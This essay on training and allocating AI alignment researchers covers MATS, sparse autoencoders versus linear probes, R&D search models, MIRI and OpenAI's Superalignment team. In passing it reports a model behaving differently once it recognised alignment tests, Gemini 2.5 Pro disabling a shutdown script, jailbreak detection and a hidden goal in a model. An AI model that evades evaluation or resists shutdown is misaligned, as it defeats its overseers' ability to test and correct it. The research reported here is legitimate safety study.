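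Employers have trouble detecting research taste. Some told MATS that a three-month project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would forgo the research those people would have produced in longer projects. Longer placements suit programmes designed to develop taste, while short trials suit those designed mainly to find people who already have it. Employers also asked for structured assessments from mentors whose standards they knew, since nearly everyone gets praised in ordinary academic references.

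A programme could test part of its teaching with little effort. According to the 2024 study, experienced iterators make confident predictions about how an experiment will turn out. Fellows could write down a prediction before each experiment, and the programme could check whether their accuracy improved between the first month and the last. It could test whether mentoring caused any improvement by randomly assigning half the fellows to discuss every prediction with a mentor. These predictions would show only whether fellows understand the experiments they are running. The programme could test whether fellows choose good projects by having them rank several proposals, then comparing the rankings with what the projects had achieved a year or two later.

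Resolution also wants people who can recognise taste in others, which it compares to a university giving its best young professors larger laboratories. It plans to let a handful of research directors choose their own directions and staff. A funder who can't assess each project can similarly pick people with good judgement and let them allocate the rest, though a mistake about one director then affects a whole team.

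### What AI has made cheaper and dearer

AI has made it much easier to write experimental code, run well-defined experiments and prove precisely stated conjectures. Irving expects AI to automate theory better than experimental work in some respects, because a proof gives a clear test of success. People would then mainly choose the definitions, which Resolution's founders think may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also think present models are worse than the best human researchers at judging what is worth doing.

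According to MATS, senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when generated code is badly designed and can explain what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers therefore expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior people who carry out technical work, and more for judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems.

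Beginners still need to learn to write code and run experiments. Those who can now recognise a bad design learned to do so by building things themselves, and iterators develop taste partly by running many experiments. With agents, a beginner who used to finish two experiments a month might finish ten, and so get more chances to compare a prediction with a result. But a beginner who lets the agent choose the experiment, run it and explain the outcome may learn very little.

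Skills that are scarce now may also become easy to obtain as AI systems improve. Irving thinks AI systems' judgement on loosely defined tasks lags behind their ability on checkable ones, but not by years, and he expects superintelligence in two to three years. If he is right, somebody who starts a five-year path to good research taste today could finish after AI systems have acquired it. Resolution already plans to collect examples of its researchers' judgement to train models on.

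The shortage of supervisors already affects employment, however AI's judgement develops. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire or develop people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. They would like others to create something like postdoctoral posts for young researchers with their own ideas. Without such posts, employers will compete for the same few experienced people, and beginners will have nowhere to gain the experience those employers want.

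## Training people before the direction is clear

A training programme has to decide what to teach before anyone knows which research approach will work. It can teach one approach in depth, teach skills that several approaches share, or wait. The skills it teaches may stop being useful, and trainees may keep defending the approach they learned. Programmes may also mistake a popular approach for a promising one. Mentors give up research time to teach, and some trainees don't find a job or end up building more capable AI. We have a good case study of skills that stopped being useful and rough surveys of where trainees go, but the evidence on whether trainees keep defending the approach they learned is mostly anecdotal.

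### Five years, with the answer after two

Suppose a deadline is five years away and the right route becomes clear after two years. Specialising takes a year. A specialist produces 1 unit of useful research a year on the right route and 0.3 on a wrong one. Someone with a year of broad training produces 0.6 units a year on any route and can later specialise in half a year. The planner's first guess at the route has a 30% chance of being right.

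| Choice | Output if the guess is right | Output if it is wrong | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train broadly, specialise when the route is clear | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Specialise now, retrain if wrong | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| Wait two years, then specialise | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The broadly trained person works for a year at 0.6 of the full rate, spends six months specialising and has two and a half years left at the full rate. The specialist who guessed wrong works for a year at 0.3 of the full rate, spends the next year retraining and has two years left at the full rate. Waiting does worst because the training still takes a year and starts later, although the figure for waiting excludes what people achieve in other jobs in the meantime.

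If the probability of guessing right is p, specialising now produces 4p + 2.3(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 3.1 only if p is above about 0.47. Few planners could be that confident in a single route.

The result depends heavily on how much faster broad training makes later learning. If a broadly trained person also needs a full year to specialise, their output falls to 2.6, and specialising now is better whenever the first guess has more than about an 18% chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, the two choices are equal when a broadly trained person takes about nine and a half months to specialise. A programme that advertises general skills should therefore measure how long its graduates take to become useful on a route new to them.

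### What sparse autoencoders do, and who learned them

Interpretability provides a real test of these risks. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. People can't read the list directly, because concepts correspond to combinations of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

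activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern in a given piece of text. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one text. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately from few features. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept a person could name. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* describes the plan as splitting a model's activations into such parts to help people identify deception and other misbehaviour.

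There are only rough figures for how many newcomers went into SAE work. At MATS, 44% of fellows' research in the winter of 2023–24 was on interpretability, and one mentor had ten fellows. The programme planned to reduce the interpretability share to 35% the next summer. Some of these projects didn't involve SAEs, so both percentages are upper limits. For 2025, Shallow Review estimates that 50 to 100 FTEs worked on SAEs and closely related methods, and lists more than forty papers. McAleese counted 122 FTEs in all of interpretability that year. The two estimates use different methods, but SAEs clearly took up a large part of interpretability work.

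### What happened when researchers compared them with simpler tools

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of SAEs and linear probes. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a weight and gives a yes or no answer based on the sum. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

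The team trained detectors of harmful requests on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data.

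The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't learn the training examples. With about twenty features, it handled prompts like those it had trained on but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information the task required.

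SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. But the team thought they could plausibly have found these without SAEs, given more time.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed course because of this experiment alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not consistently beat simple methods when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as much more negative than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier. Other groups had disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and guessed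 that the field had somewhat over-invested in it.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, which is one difficulty with all these tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered 9% of those features.

### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a wider change of direction. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged its progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations from a given number of features. It now considers this a serious tactical error. Nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what a slightly more accurate SAE could do.

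The team now tries the simplest methods first, starting from a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models. In its main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this method, which needed only one pair of prompts.

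Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already told 80,000 Hours that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours notes that the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that the newer approach, pragmatic interpretability, had 30 to 60 full-time equivalents in 2025, fewer than the older one.

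### The defence of the method

*Position* (2025) defends SAEs by arguing that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, such as harmful intent. A probe can learn such a concept directly from labeled examples, while SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind largely accepts this distinction. SAEs have helped researchers discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and helped another team extract a goal deliberately hidden in a model. The remaining disagreement is over how many researchers should work on SAEs, given such discoveries.

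The blogger agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that SAEs did not help with agarriga's own research, but are the best attempt so far to break a model's thinking into concepts. The essay describes finding those concepts as the only way to understand that thinking fully.

Another interpretability researcher objected that the harmful-intent test was mostly not a test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might fail to beat a linear probe, because a detector built from a few understandable concepts need not generalise better than one that uses all the available information. If so, the result is evidence against using interpretability this way with any tool. Trainees who learned SAEs can switch tools and stay on the same route if only SAEs are the problem, but they may need to change routes if interpretability itself adds little to simpler methods.

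### Which skills carried over

Google DeepMind says its researchers still rely on their ability to work with a model's activations, investigate in depth why it did something, try to refute their own hypotheses and notice unexpected patterns. In one case, the team used the habits of interpretability research, but none of its special tools, to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

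Trainees have made similar moves. In a MATS project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang found a way to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example, by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what models learn when developers train them to reason. They had a model without that training write the answer and used the reasoning model mainly to decide when to go back and reconsider, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Joseph Bloom, who trained under Nanda and wrote software for SAEs, now heads Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS.

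The skill that lost most of its value was improving SAE designs on the old accuracy measure. For people like these, changing direction seems to have taken closer to the half-year in the example than the full year. But their mentors and training programme chose these cases, so someone who learned only to tune SAEs and then left the field would not appear among them. Google DeepMind's researchers also had secure jobs, plenty of computing power and access to the latest models, which make it easier to start again.

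### People who defend what they were taught

The five-year example assumes that a specialist who guessed wrong will retrain. One who refuses to retrain produces 0.3 a year for four years, or 1.2 in total instead of 2.3. If every specialist who guessed wrong refuses, the expected output of specialising now falls from 2.81 to 2.04, and specialising beats broad training only if the first guess has more than about a 68% chance of being right.

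The SAE case is mildly reassuring about how often researchers become entrenched. Smith and colleagues had invested heavily in the method and published the evidence against it themselves. Joshua Engels was a MATS fellow when he worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so trainees helped test the method as well as adding to the number of people working on it. However, these researchers had a clear comparison to learn from and could move to other work. A newcomer whose only publications concern SAEs has more to lose by admitting that the method's results are disappointing. A training programme could check for entrenchment by recording what its alumni work on a year after a strong negative result, and comparing those trained on the affected method with those trained more broadly.

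### Learning a field that has no agreed framework

Entrenchment is harder to detect when researchers don't agree on what counts as progress. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a shared framework a paradigm. Once a field has one, researchers mostly stop arguing about foundations and instead solve puzzles within it. Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", but they draw different conclusions about how newcomers should work.

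John Wentworth thinks that people in a field without a shared framework, or paradigm, need to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions, tools and strategies so that one can develop. A critic replied that explaining rarely settles anything. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival groups already consider urgent. A trainee who accepts this should find out which problems the different groups care about and attack one of them with whatever approach seems best. A third researcher argued that the first paradigm will probably be wrong in places, so alignment researchers should learn to recognise when a paradigm is failing and replace it, rather than aim simply to acquire one.

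The three views imply different kinds of training. Under Wentworth's view, trainees would practice arguing about assumptions. Under his critic's view, they would read widely and then produce a result that outsiders respect. Under the third, they would learn to test a method's foundations as well as use it.

All three depend on good judges, but alignment has no solved cases to check their judgment against. Respected researchers decide what good research is, and newcomers earn respect by producing it, so a mistaken standard could survive for a long time. SAEs seemed to give interpretability an agreed standard, because anyone could try to reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. Researchers could measure this progress precisely without knowing whether it was useful.

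Popularity probably made this worse. In 2024, interpretability was the most popular subject among both MATS applicants and potential mentors, so a programme that followed either group's preferences would have kept training people for it. Still, the claim that the field over-invested is Smith and colleagues' judgement, made after they had seen the results. They also thought the large investment had been easiest to justify while it seemed possible that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, so it may have been reasonable at the time.

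The easiest safeguard may be to teach every method alongside its strongest simple alternative. Trainees who learned SAEs in 2024 could have spent a week comparing them with linear probes on a practical task, and some would have discovered the SAEs' weakness themselves.

One reader of Google DeepMind's plan objected to this kind of discipline, arguing that people who must explain in advance how their research will help are unlikely to make fundamental discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said what their theories would be good for before they had them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It wants some to continue, but suspects there is already too much because many researchers enjoy it most. As a compromise, a training programme could start trainees on a problem with a measurable outcome and give them more freedom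 once they have shown that they can abandon a bad idea. Google DeepMind likewise advises people early in their careers to start with a tentative task, since free exploration requires more research taste.

### What teaching costs mentors

Supervisors are scarce, so their time is a large part of the resources that training uses. In an analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, which places around 120 fellows with around 100 mentors. If each fellow needs four hours of guidance a week for twelve weeks, the mentors give 5,760 hours in total, or 3.6 years of one person's work at 1,600 hours a year. In return, the fellows work 57,600 hours at forty hours a week.

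Even if every fellow left the field afterwards, the programme would be worthwhile if ten hours of a supervised fellow's research were worth more than one hour of the mentor's own. That is plausible for experiments on a well-defined question, but much less plausible if the mentor might otherwise find a flaw in a whole line of research. The best mentor for a fellow may therefore be someone whose own research is easier to replace, such as a good amplifier.

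Mentors also spend time choosing fellows. MATS reduced this work in 2026 by using language models to screen and score applications, and only about 600 people reached the stage at which mentors ranked their own applicants. When someone does a second fellowship, it takes up another mentor's time. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the public profiles of 647 alumni of nine programmes and found that 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. One reader thought this was no cause for concern, since some people need six months to change careers instead of three, but the figure could rise if graduates can't find jobs.

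### Trainees who find no post

Around 2,000 research fellows are in training this year, and programmes appear to be growing faster than entry-level jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every role that eight AI safety organisations were advertising through public feeds on 17 June. Of the 69 roles, 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles.

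Four jobs open on one day would mean about 25 a year at these eight organisations if each stayed open for two months. The sample also leaves out the AI companies, most other employers and every job filled through personal contacts. The snapshot is therefore better evidence that advertised jobs favour experienced people than it is of how many fellows will be disappointed.

Surveys of earlier trainees report much better results. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without formally defining AI safety work. The estimate also covered only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on this number and suggests that the true rate could be lower for short or remote programmes.

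Richards (2024) reports a similar result from a MATS survey, in which 78% of 72 respondents were working on alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Only 46% of alumni responded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. These alumni all finished before programmes reached their present size, so their success doesn't show that the field can absorb 2,000 graduates in one year.

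### What happened when US biomedical funding doubled

American biomedical research is a larger case of training outgrowing the available careers. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, scientists had not foreseen how large or how fast the increase would be.

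Laboratories could quickly create temporary posts for postdocs, researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that many of the additional postdocs had trained abroad because American universities couldn't produce new doctorates as fast. It also reports that permanent faculty posts did not increase to match. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* is somewhat more positive. It reports that medical schools had 48% more faculty with doctorates in 2004 than in 1993, but that count is not limited to permanent posts. The number then fell by 1% over the next two years. A student who was attracted by the boom and started a five-year doctorate in 1999 would have finished just as the growth stopped.

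Permanent academic posts were scarce even for the strongest candidates. Only 27% of the holders of a prestigious NIH fellowship who became postdocs in 1992–94 were in tenured or tenure-track posts eight years later. More of the group ended up in industry than in tenured research posts. The doubling of the NIH budget didn't cause their difficulties, since they had started before it, and it probably helped them.

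Laboratories had come to depend on growth. *The writing on the wall* describes how competition for grants led institutions to hire more investigators, build more laboratories, pay more salaries from grant money and bring in more trainees, which increased competition for the next round of grants. Bourne (2013), in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, objects particularly to relying on trainees for most of the research workforce. A laboratory that does so needs new students every year to run its experiments, whether or not they will have careers afterwards. The demand for money and posts continued after the budget stopped growing. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, concluded that a false belief in endless growth had made the system so competitive that it was discouraging outstanding students from entering.

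Alignment programmes also use trainees to do research, and most rely on a few funders. If those funders stopped increasing their grants, the number of permanent jobs could level off while fellows continued to arrive. The harm to each person would be smaller than in biomedicine, since a fellowship takes months and a doctorate takes years. Programmes could also reduce their intake within a few months. But alignment could end up with too many people for its posts, as biomedicine did, and also have trained them for the wrong research direction.

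Many biomedical researchers found a good alternative in the biotechnology industry. The obvious alternative for alignment trainees is the AI industry, so if there are too few safety posts, trainees could end up building more capable systems instead.

### Trainees who build more capable AI

Few known alumni work on AI capabilities so far. Richards reports 1.4%, or one of 72 respondents. MATS later clarified that three alumni from the relevant programmes had reported such work, two of them too late to be included in the statistics. Clay estimated that roughly 30 of 647 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams. If 4.5% of this year's 2,000 fellows took such jobs, that would be 90 people.

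Neither figure includes people on safety teams whose work also makes products more useful. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* worried about this broader effect and asked whether preparing people for the large AI companies was the best use of a training programme. The answer depends on whether safety staff change what a company does or mainly help it sell a more reliable product, and career surveys can't show which.

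The figures also include people who would have joined an AI company anyway. A programme could better estimate its effect by following applicants it narrowly rejected. If 3% of the rejected applicants and 5% of its fellows went into capabilities work, the programme would probably be responsible for about two of every five such moves by its fellows. The same comparison would show how many people it had added to alignment.

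### The case for training people now

Trainees can also open up new research directions. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. One result was subliminal learning, in which one model passes traits to another through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In another MATS project, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make things up, and came across features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know.

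MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations. Apollo Research is one of these, and its chief executive thinks it almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. MATS selects ambitious people, some of whom would have founded something anyway, but even a few organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist could matter more than many extra staff working on an existing approach.

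Much of what fellows gain is also useful whichever research direction they take. In the alumni survey that MATS analysed in 2026, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said they had got a reference from their mentor. Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to answer. Still, connections and references keep their value when a method fails, and they are among the general resources that Toby Ord recommended building early.

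The strongest reason to train people early is that a field needs researchers to find out which route is right. In the five-year example, the answer arrives after two years whatever anyone does, but in practice someone has to find it. Smith and colleagues could give SAEs a fair trial because they knew the method well. When their first results were disappointing, they suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they retrained and retested them. People with only a broad education might have missed this possibility and rejected the method for a bad reason.

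Suppose a programme can train ten people, and the right direction becomes clear only if at least two people specialise now. If all ten train broadly, nobody finds the answer, and each produces 0.6 units of output a year for four years, or 24 in total. If two specialise in the best guess and eight train broadly, the expected total is 30.4. If somebody elsewhere were certain to find the answer in time, training all ten broadly would produce 31. Training two specialists therefore reduces expected output by 0.6 if they turn out to be unnecessary and increases it by 6.4 if they are needed. The programme should train them unless it is more than about 91% sure that somebody elsewhere will find the answer in time.

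## When to move people off a route

Once specialists start getting results, planners have to decide whether those results justify moving people. They can treat allocation as a sequence of tests in which they fund some work, look at the outcome, and then continue, stop or try something else. Economists have good rules for this when each test has a clear result. Clear results are rare in alignment research, so planners also need to decide in advance what they will count as failure.

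### Running several efforts until one pulls ahead

The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND while working on the US Air Force's development policy. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

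*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs, each with a 40% chance of being good. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design then takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 64%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million.

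| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are better still. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had considered only prototypes that run at the same time. Building them one after another is slow but saves money, since a good first design makes the others unnecessary. It beats building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

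In alignment, a prototype might be six people working on a small model for a year, before anyone pays thirty people to build the method into a company's training system. An early deadline makes delay more harmful and favours running several such teams at once. Scherer adds that testing in sequence becomes more attractive when each finished project helps people design the next.

His best-known example is the atomic bomb. American authorities began with five ways of producing the material for it and took four into production. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered centrifuges one of the best options, but the engineering proved intractable, and in November 1942 they cancelled the planned plant. Poorer countries later came to prefer centrifuges. Cancelling the plant may still have been right, because a method that works decades later is no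 use to a project with a wartime deadline.

### Why a long shot can come first

When a planner can run only one test at a time, the order matters. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a reward X. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best reward found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, which solves

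c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the box might contain. If the searcher already holds a reward of exactly z, the expected improvement from opening the box just pays for opening it. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the z of every box still closed.

For example, two research options might each require an investment of 1 to try. The long shot returns 10 with probability 0.2, and the safer option returns 4 with probability 0.8.

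- For the long shot, 1 = 0.2 × (10 − z), so z = 5.
- For the safer option, 1 = 0.8 × (4 − z), so z = 2.75.

Someone who can try both options should start with the long shot, even though the safer option is worth more on its own (0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2, against 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1). If the long shot succeeds, they stop with 10, and if it fails, they still have the safer option, worth 2.2. Starting with the long shot is therefore worth −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2.76.

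Starting with the safer option gives 2.56. Even if it succeeds, the searcher holds only 4, which is below 5, so the long shot is still worth trying and they always pay for both trials. Starting with the long shot saves the second payment one time in five, which accounts for the whole 0.2 difference.

The long shot goes first because its success would be worth more, which isn't true of every unlikely idea. If success were worth 10 for both options, the safer one would have a z of 8.75 and should go first. A planner who wants to start with an unusual alignment route therefore has to explain why its success would be worth more than an ordinary route's, perhaps because the method would still work for far more capable systems.

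Deadlines also weaken the case for trying the riskier option first. With time for only one trial, the safer option is better by 2.2 to 1. In this example, it should go first if there is more than about a 14% chance that time will run out before a second trial. Weitzman also expected a binding deadline to push searchers towards less risky options.

### Where the rule fails for alignment

Weitzman's model assumes that a searcher who opens a box sees exactly what is inside, but an alignment team may mistake a failure for a success. Suppose the safer option's result is always clear, but a failed long shot sometimes passes its test. If a failed long shot would pass more than about one time in five, the team should try the safer option first, because a searcher who believes a false success stops looking.

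The rule also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Many alignment routes share assumptions, so one result can change the prospects of several. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes that are informative about the rest, but he found no simple rule for this. In Dung and Mai's comparison, six of seven techniques depended on models generalising safely from their alignment training. An experiment testing that assumption could be worth running first even if it used a mediocre technique.

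A method may also work on today's systems and fail on later ones. The searcher would then have to reopen the box with each new generation of models and could never be sure the search was finished. The rule also doesn't apply when several successes together are worth more than the best one alone, so if alignment needs several methods at once, one success is not a reason to stop work on the others. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) tries to extend the rule to such cases.

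Weitzman left out research that people can abandon halfway and tests that run side by side, though he hoped his rule would be a rough guide in such cases. For alignment, the rule is most useful for asking how good a success on each route would have to be, and how few resources the test would have to use, for that route to be the next one to try.

### Giving up too early

Groups can also abandon a good route because of one misleading result. In 1954 a doctor named Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from over 1,000 patients and reported that none could live there. Most researchers then dropped the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about thirty years later and won a Nobel Prize for it.

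The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history in 2010 to motivate a model of how scientists share results. Each simulated scientist chooses between two methods with slightly different success rates. In every round, they use the method they think is better, see how often it works, and update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Because nobody tests the method they think is worse, a run of bad luck with the better method can end all work on it, leaving no new evidence to correct the mistake.

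Zollman compared groups of scientists who all saw each other's results with groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. The well-connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often, because one unlucky batch of data reached everyone at once. In the sparser groups, a few people usually kept using the better method long enough to show that it was better.

This finding holds only for very hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wide range of settings. The success rates of Zollman's two methods differed by 0.001. In a batch of 1,000 trials, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.016, sixteen times as much. With a larger difference, bigger batches or a larger group, sharing less lost its advantage and only caused delay.

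Alignment may well be one of the hard cases, since it has few researchers and noisy tests. But hiding results to address this would slow the field, which may have only a few years. Scientists who stubbornly stick with their method can also keep it from being abandoned, though in Zollman's model a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O’Connor (2022) prefer to leave communication open and have funders protect some of the less promising work. Most of the money would go to the leading approaches and a smaller share to the others, with long grants for laboratories that can't easily change subject. They also suggest compensating people who take on the less promising work, since they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it.

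The kind of information researchers share matters, as well as the amount. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated chemists choosing between the old phlogiston theory of combustion and the oxygen theory. Half saw only evidence about gas and half only evidence about mass. Both halves came to favour oxygen when they told each other how strongly they supported each theory, but not when they shared only what each theory predicted. Like Zollman's, this result comes from a simulation, so it gives a modest reason for teams to publish their current confidence in a route along with their data.

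### MIRI leaves technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed direction several times. It began in 2000, aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematics of idealised agents, and in 2017 it started a new programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort.

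MIRI then spent about two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It gave two main reasons. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. It had also been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took warnings about extinction after ChatGPT came out. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

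This is the right kind of argument, because a planner should leave a route when something else looks better, even if both look bad. The evidence was harder to judge because MIRI had kept much of the 2017 research private, so outsiders couldn't check whether or how it had failed. MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, for example on safety standards.

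A reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest. Alignment research could be stuck for the same reason, in which case it needs more people with different ideas.

A failure is stronger evidence against a route when more people have tried it. In the thirty-researcher example, route A starts with a 30% chance of being workable. That chance should drop to about 8% if sixteen people work on it and fail, but only to about 21% if five do, which may not be low enough to justify leaving. The objection is therefore strong against giving up on conceptual research as a whole, but weaker against MIRI's own decision, since an organisation can reasonably leave a route that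 others might still pursue.

The move was slow and changed who worked at MIRI. Its remaining mathematicians, the agent foundations team, left in 2024 to continue independently, while MIRI built up teams for communication and technical governance. A reader of MIRI's announcement had asked whether people hired for technical work could make the change, since the skills are so different. Later that year, in reply to a forum post by Roko, a member of the communications team said the shift was a large part of why MIRI had looked quieter in 2024.

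Its output has since changed completely. MIRI (2025) lists a widely discussed book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and testimony to the Canadian House of Commons. By late 2026 MIRI was mostly publishing policy memos and commentary on the news. Its first fundraiser in six years had a goal of $6 million and raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI has drawn attention from policymakers, but governments have not made the agreement to stop that it wants. It has not said publicly what result would persuade it to change course again.

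### OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, with more than three of the four years left.

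OpenAI said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply with the rest of its research. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

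Neither explanation involves the research failing. A planner would be wrong to count the team's end as evidence against automated alignment research, because a team without the resources it needs hardly tests its route. The promise was also hard to enforce. OpenAI had announced a share of computing power over four years but no yearly amounts, so nobody outside the company could say that a delivery was late.

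Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman took over alignment at OpenAI but left for Anthropic that August, and other members of the team joined other groups at OpenAI. The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, introduced weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem Anthropic later gave its automated researchers. So work on the route continued, mostly at Anthropic, though OpenAI still does alignment research.

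The loss from dissolving a team is therefore smaller when its members can find another employer working on the same route and when they have published enough for others to continue their work. Both conditions held here, but they would not hold for a small theory group with unpublished notes and one funder.

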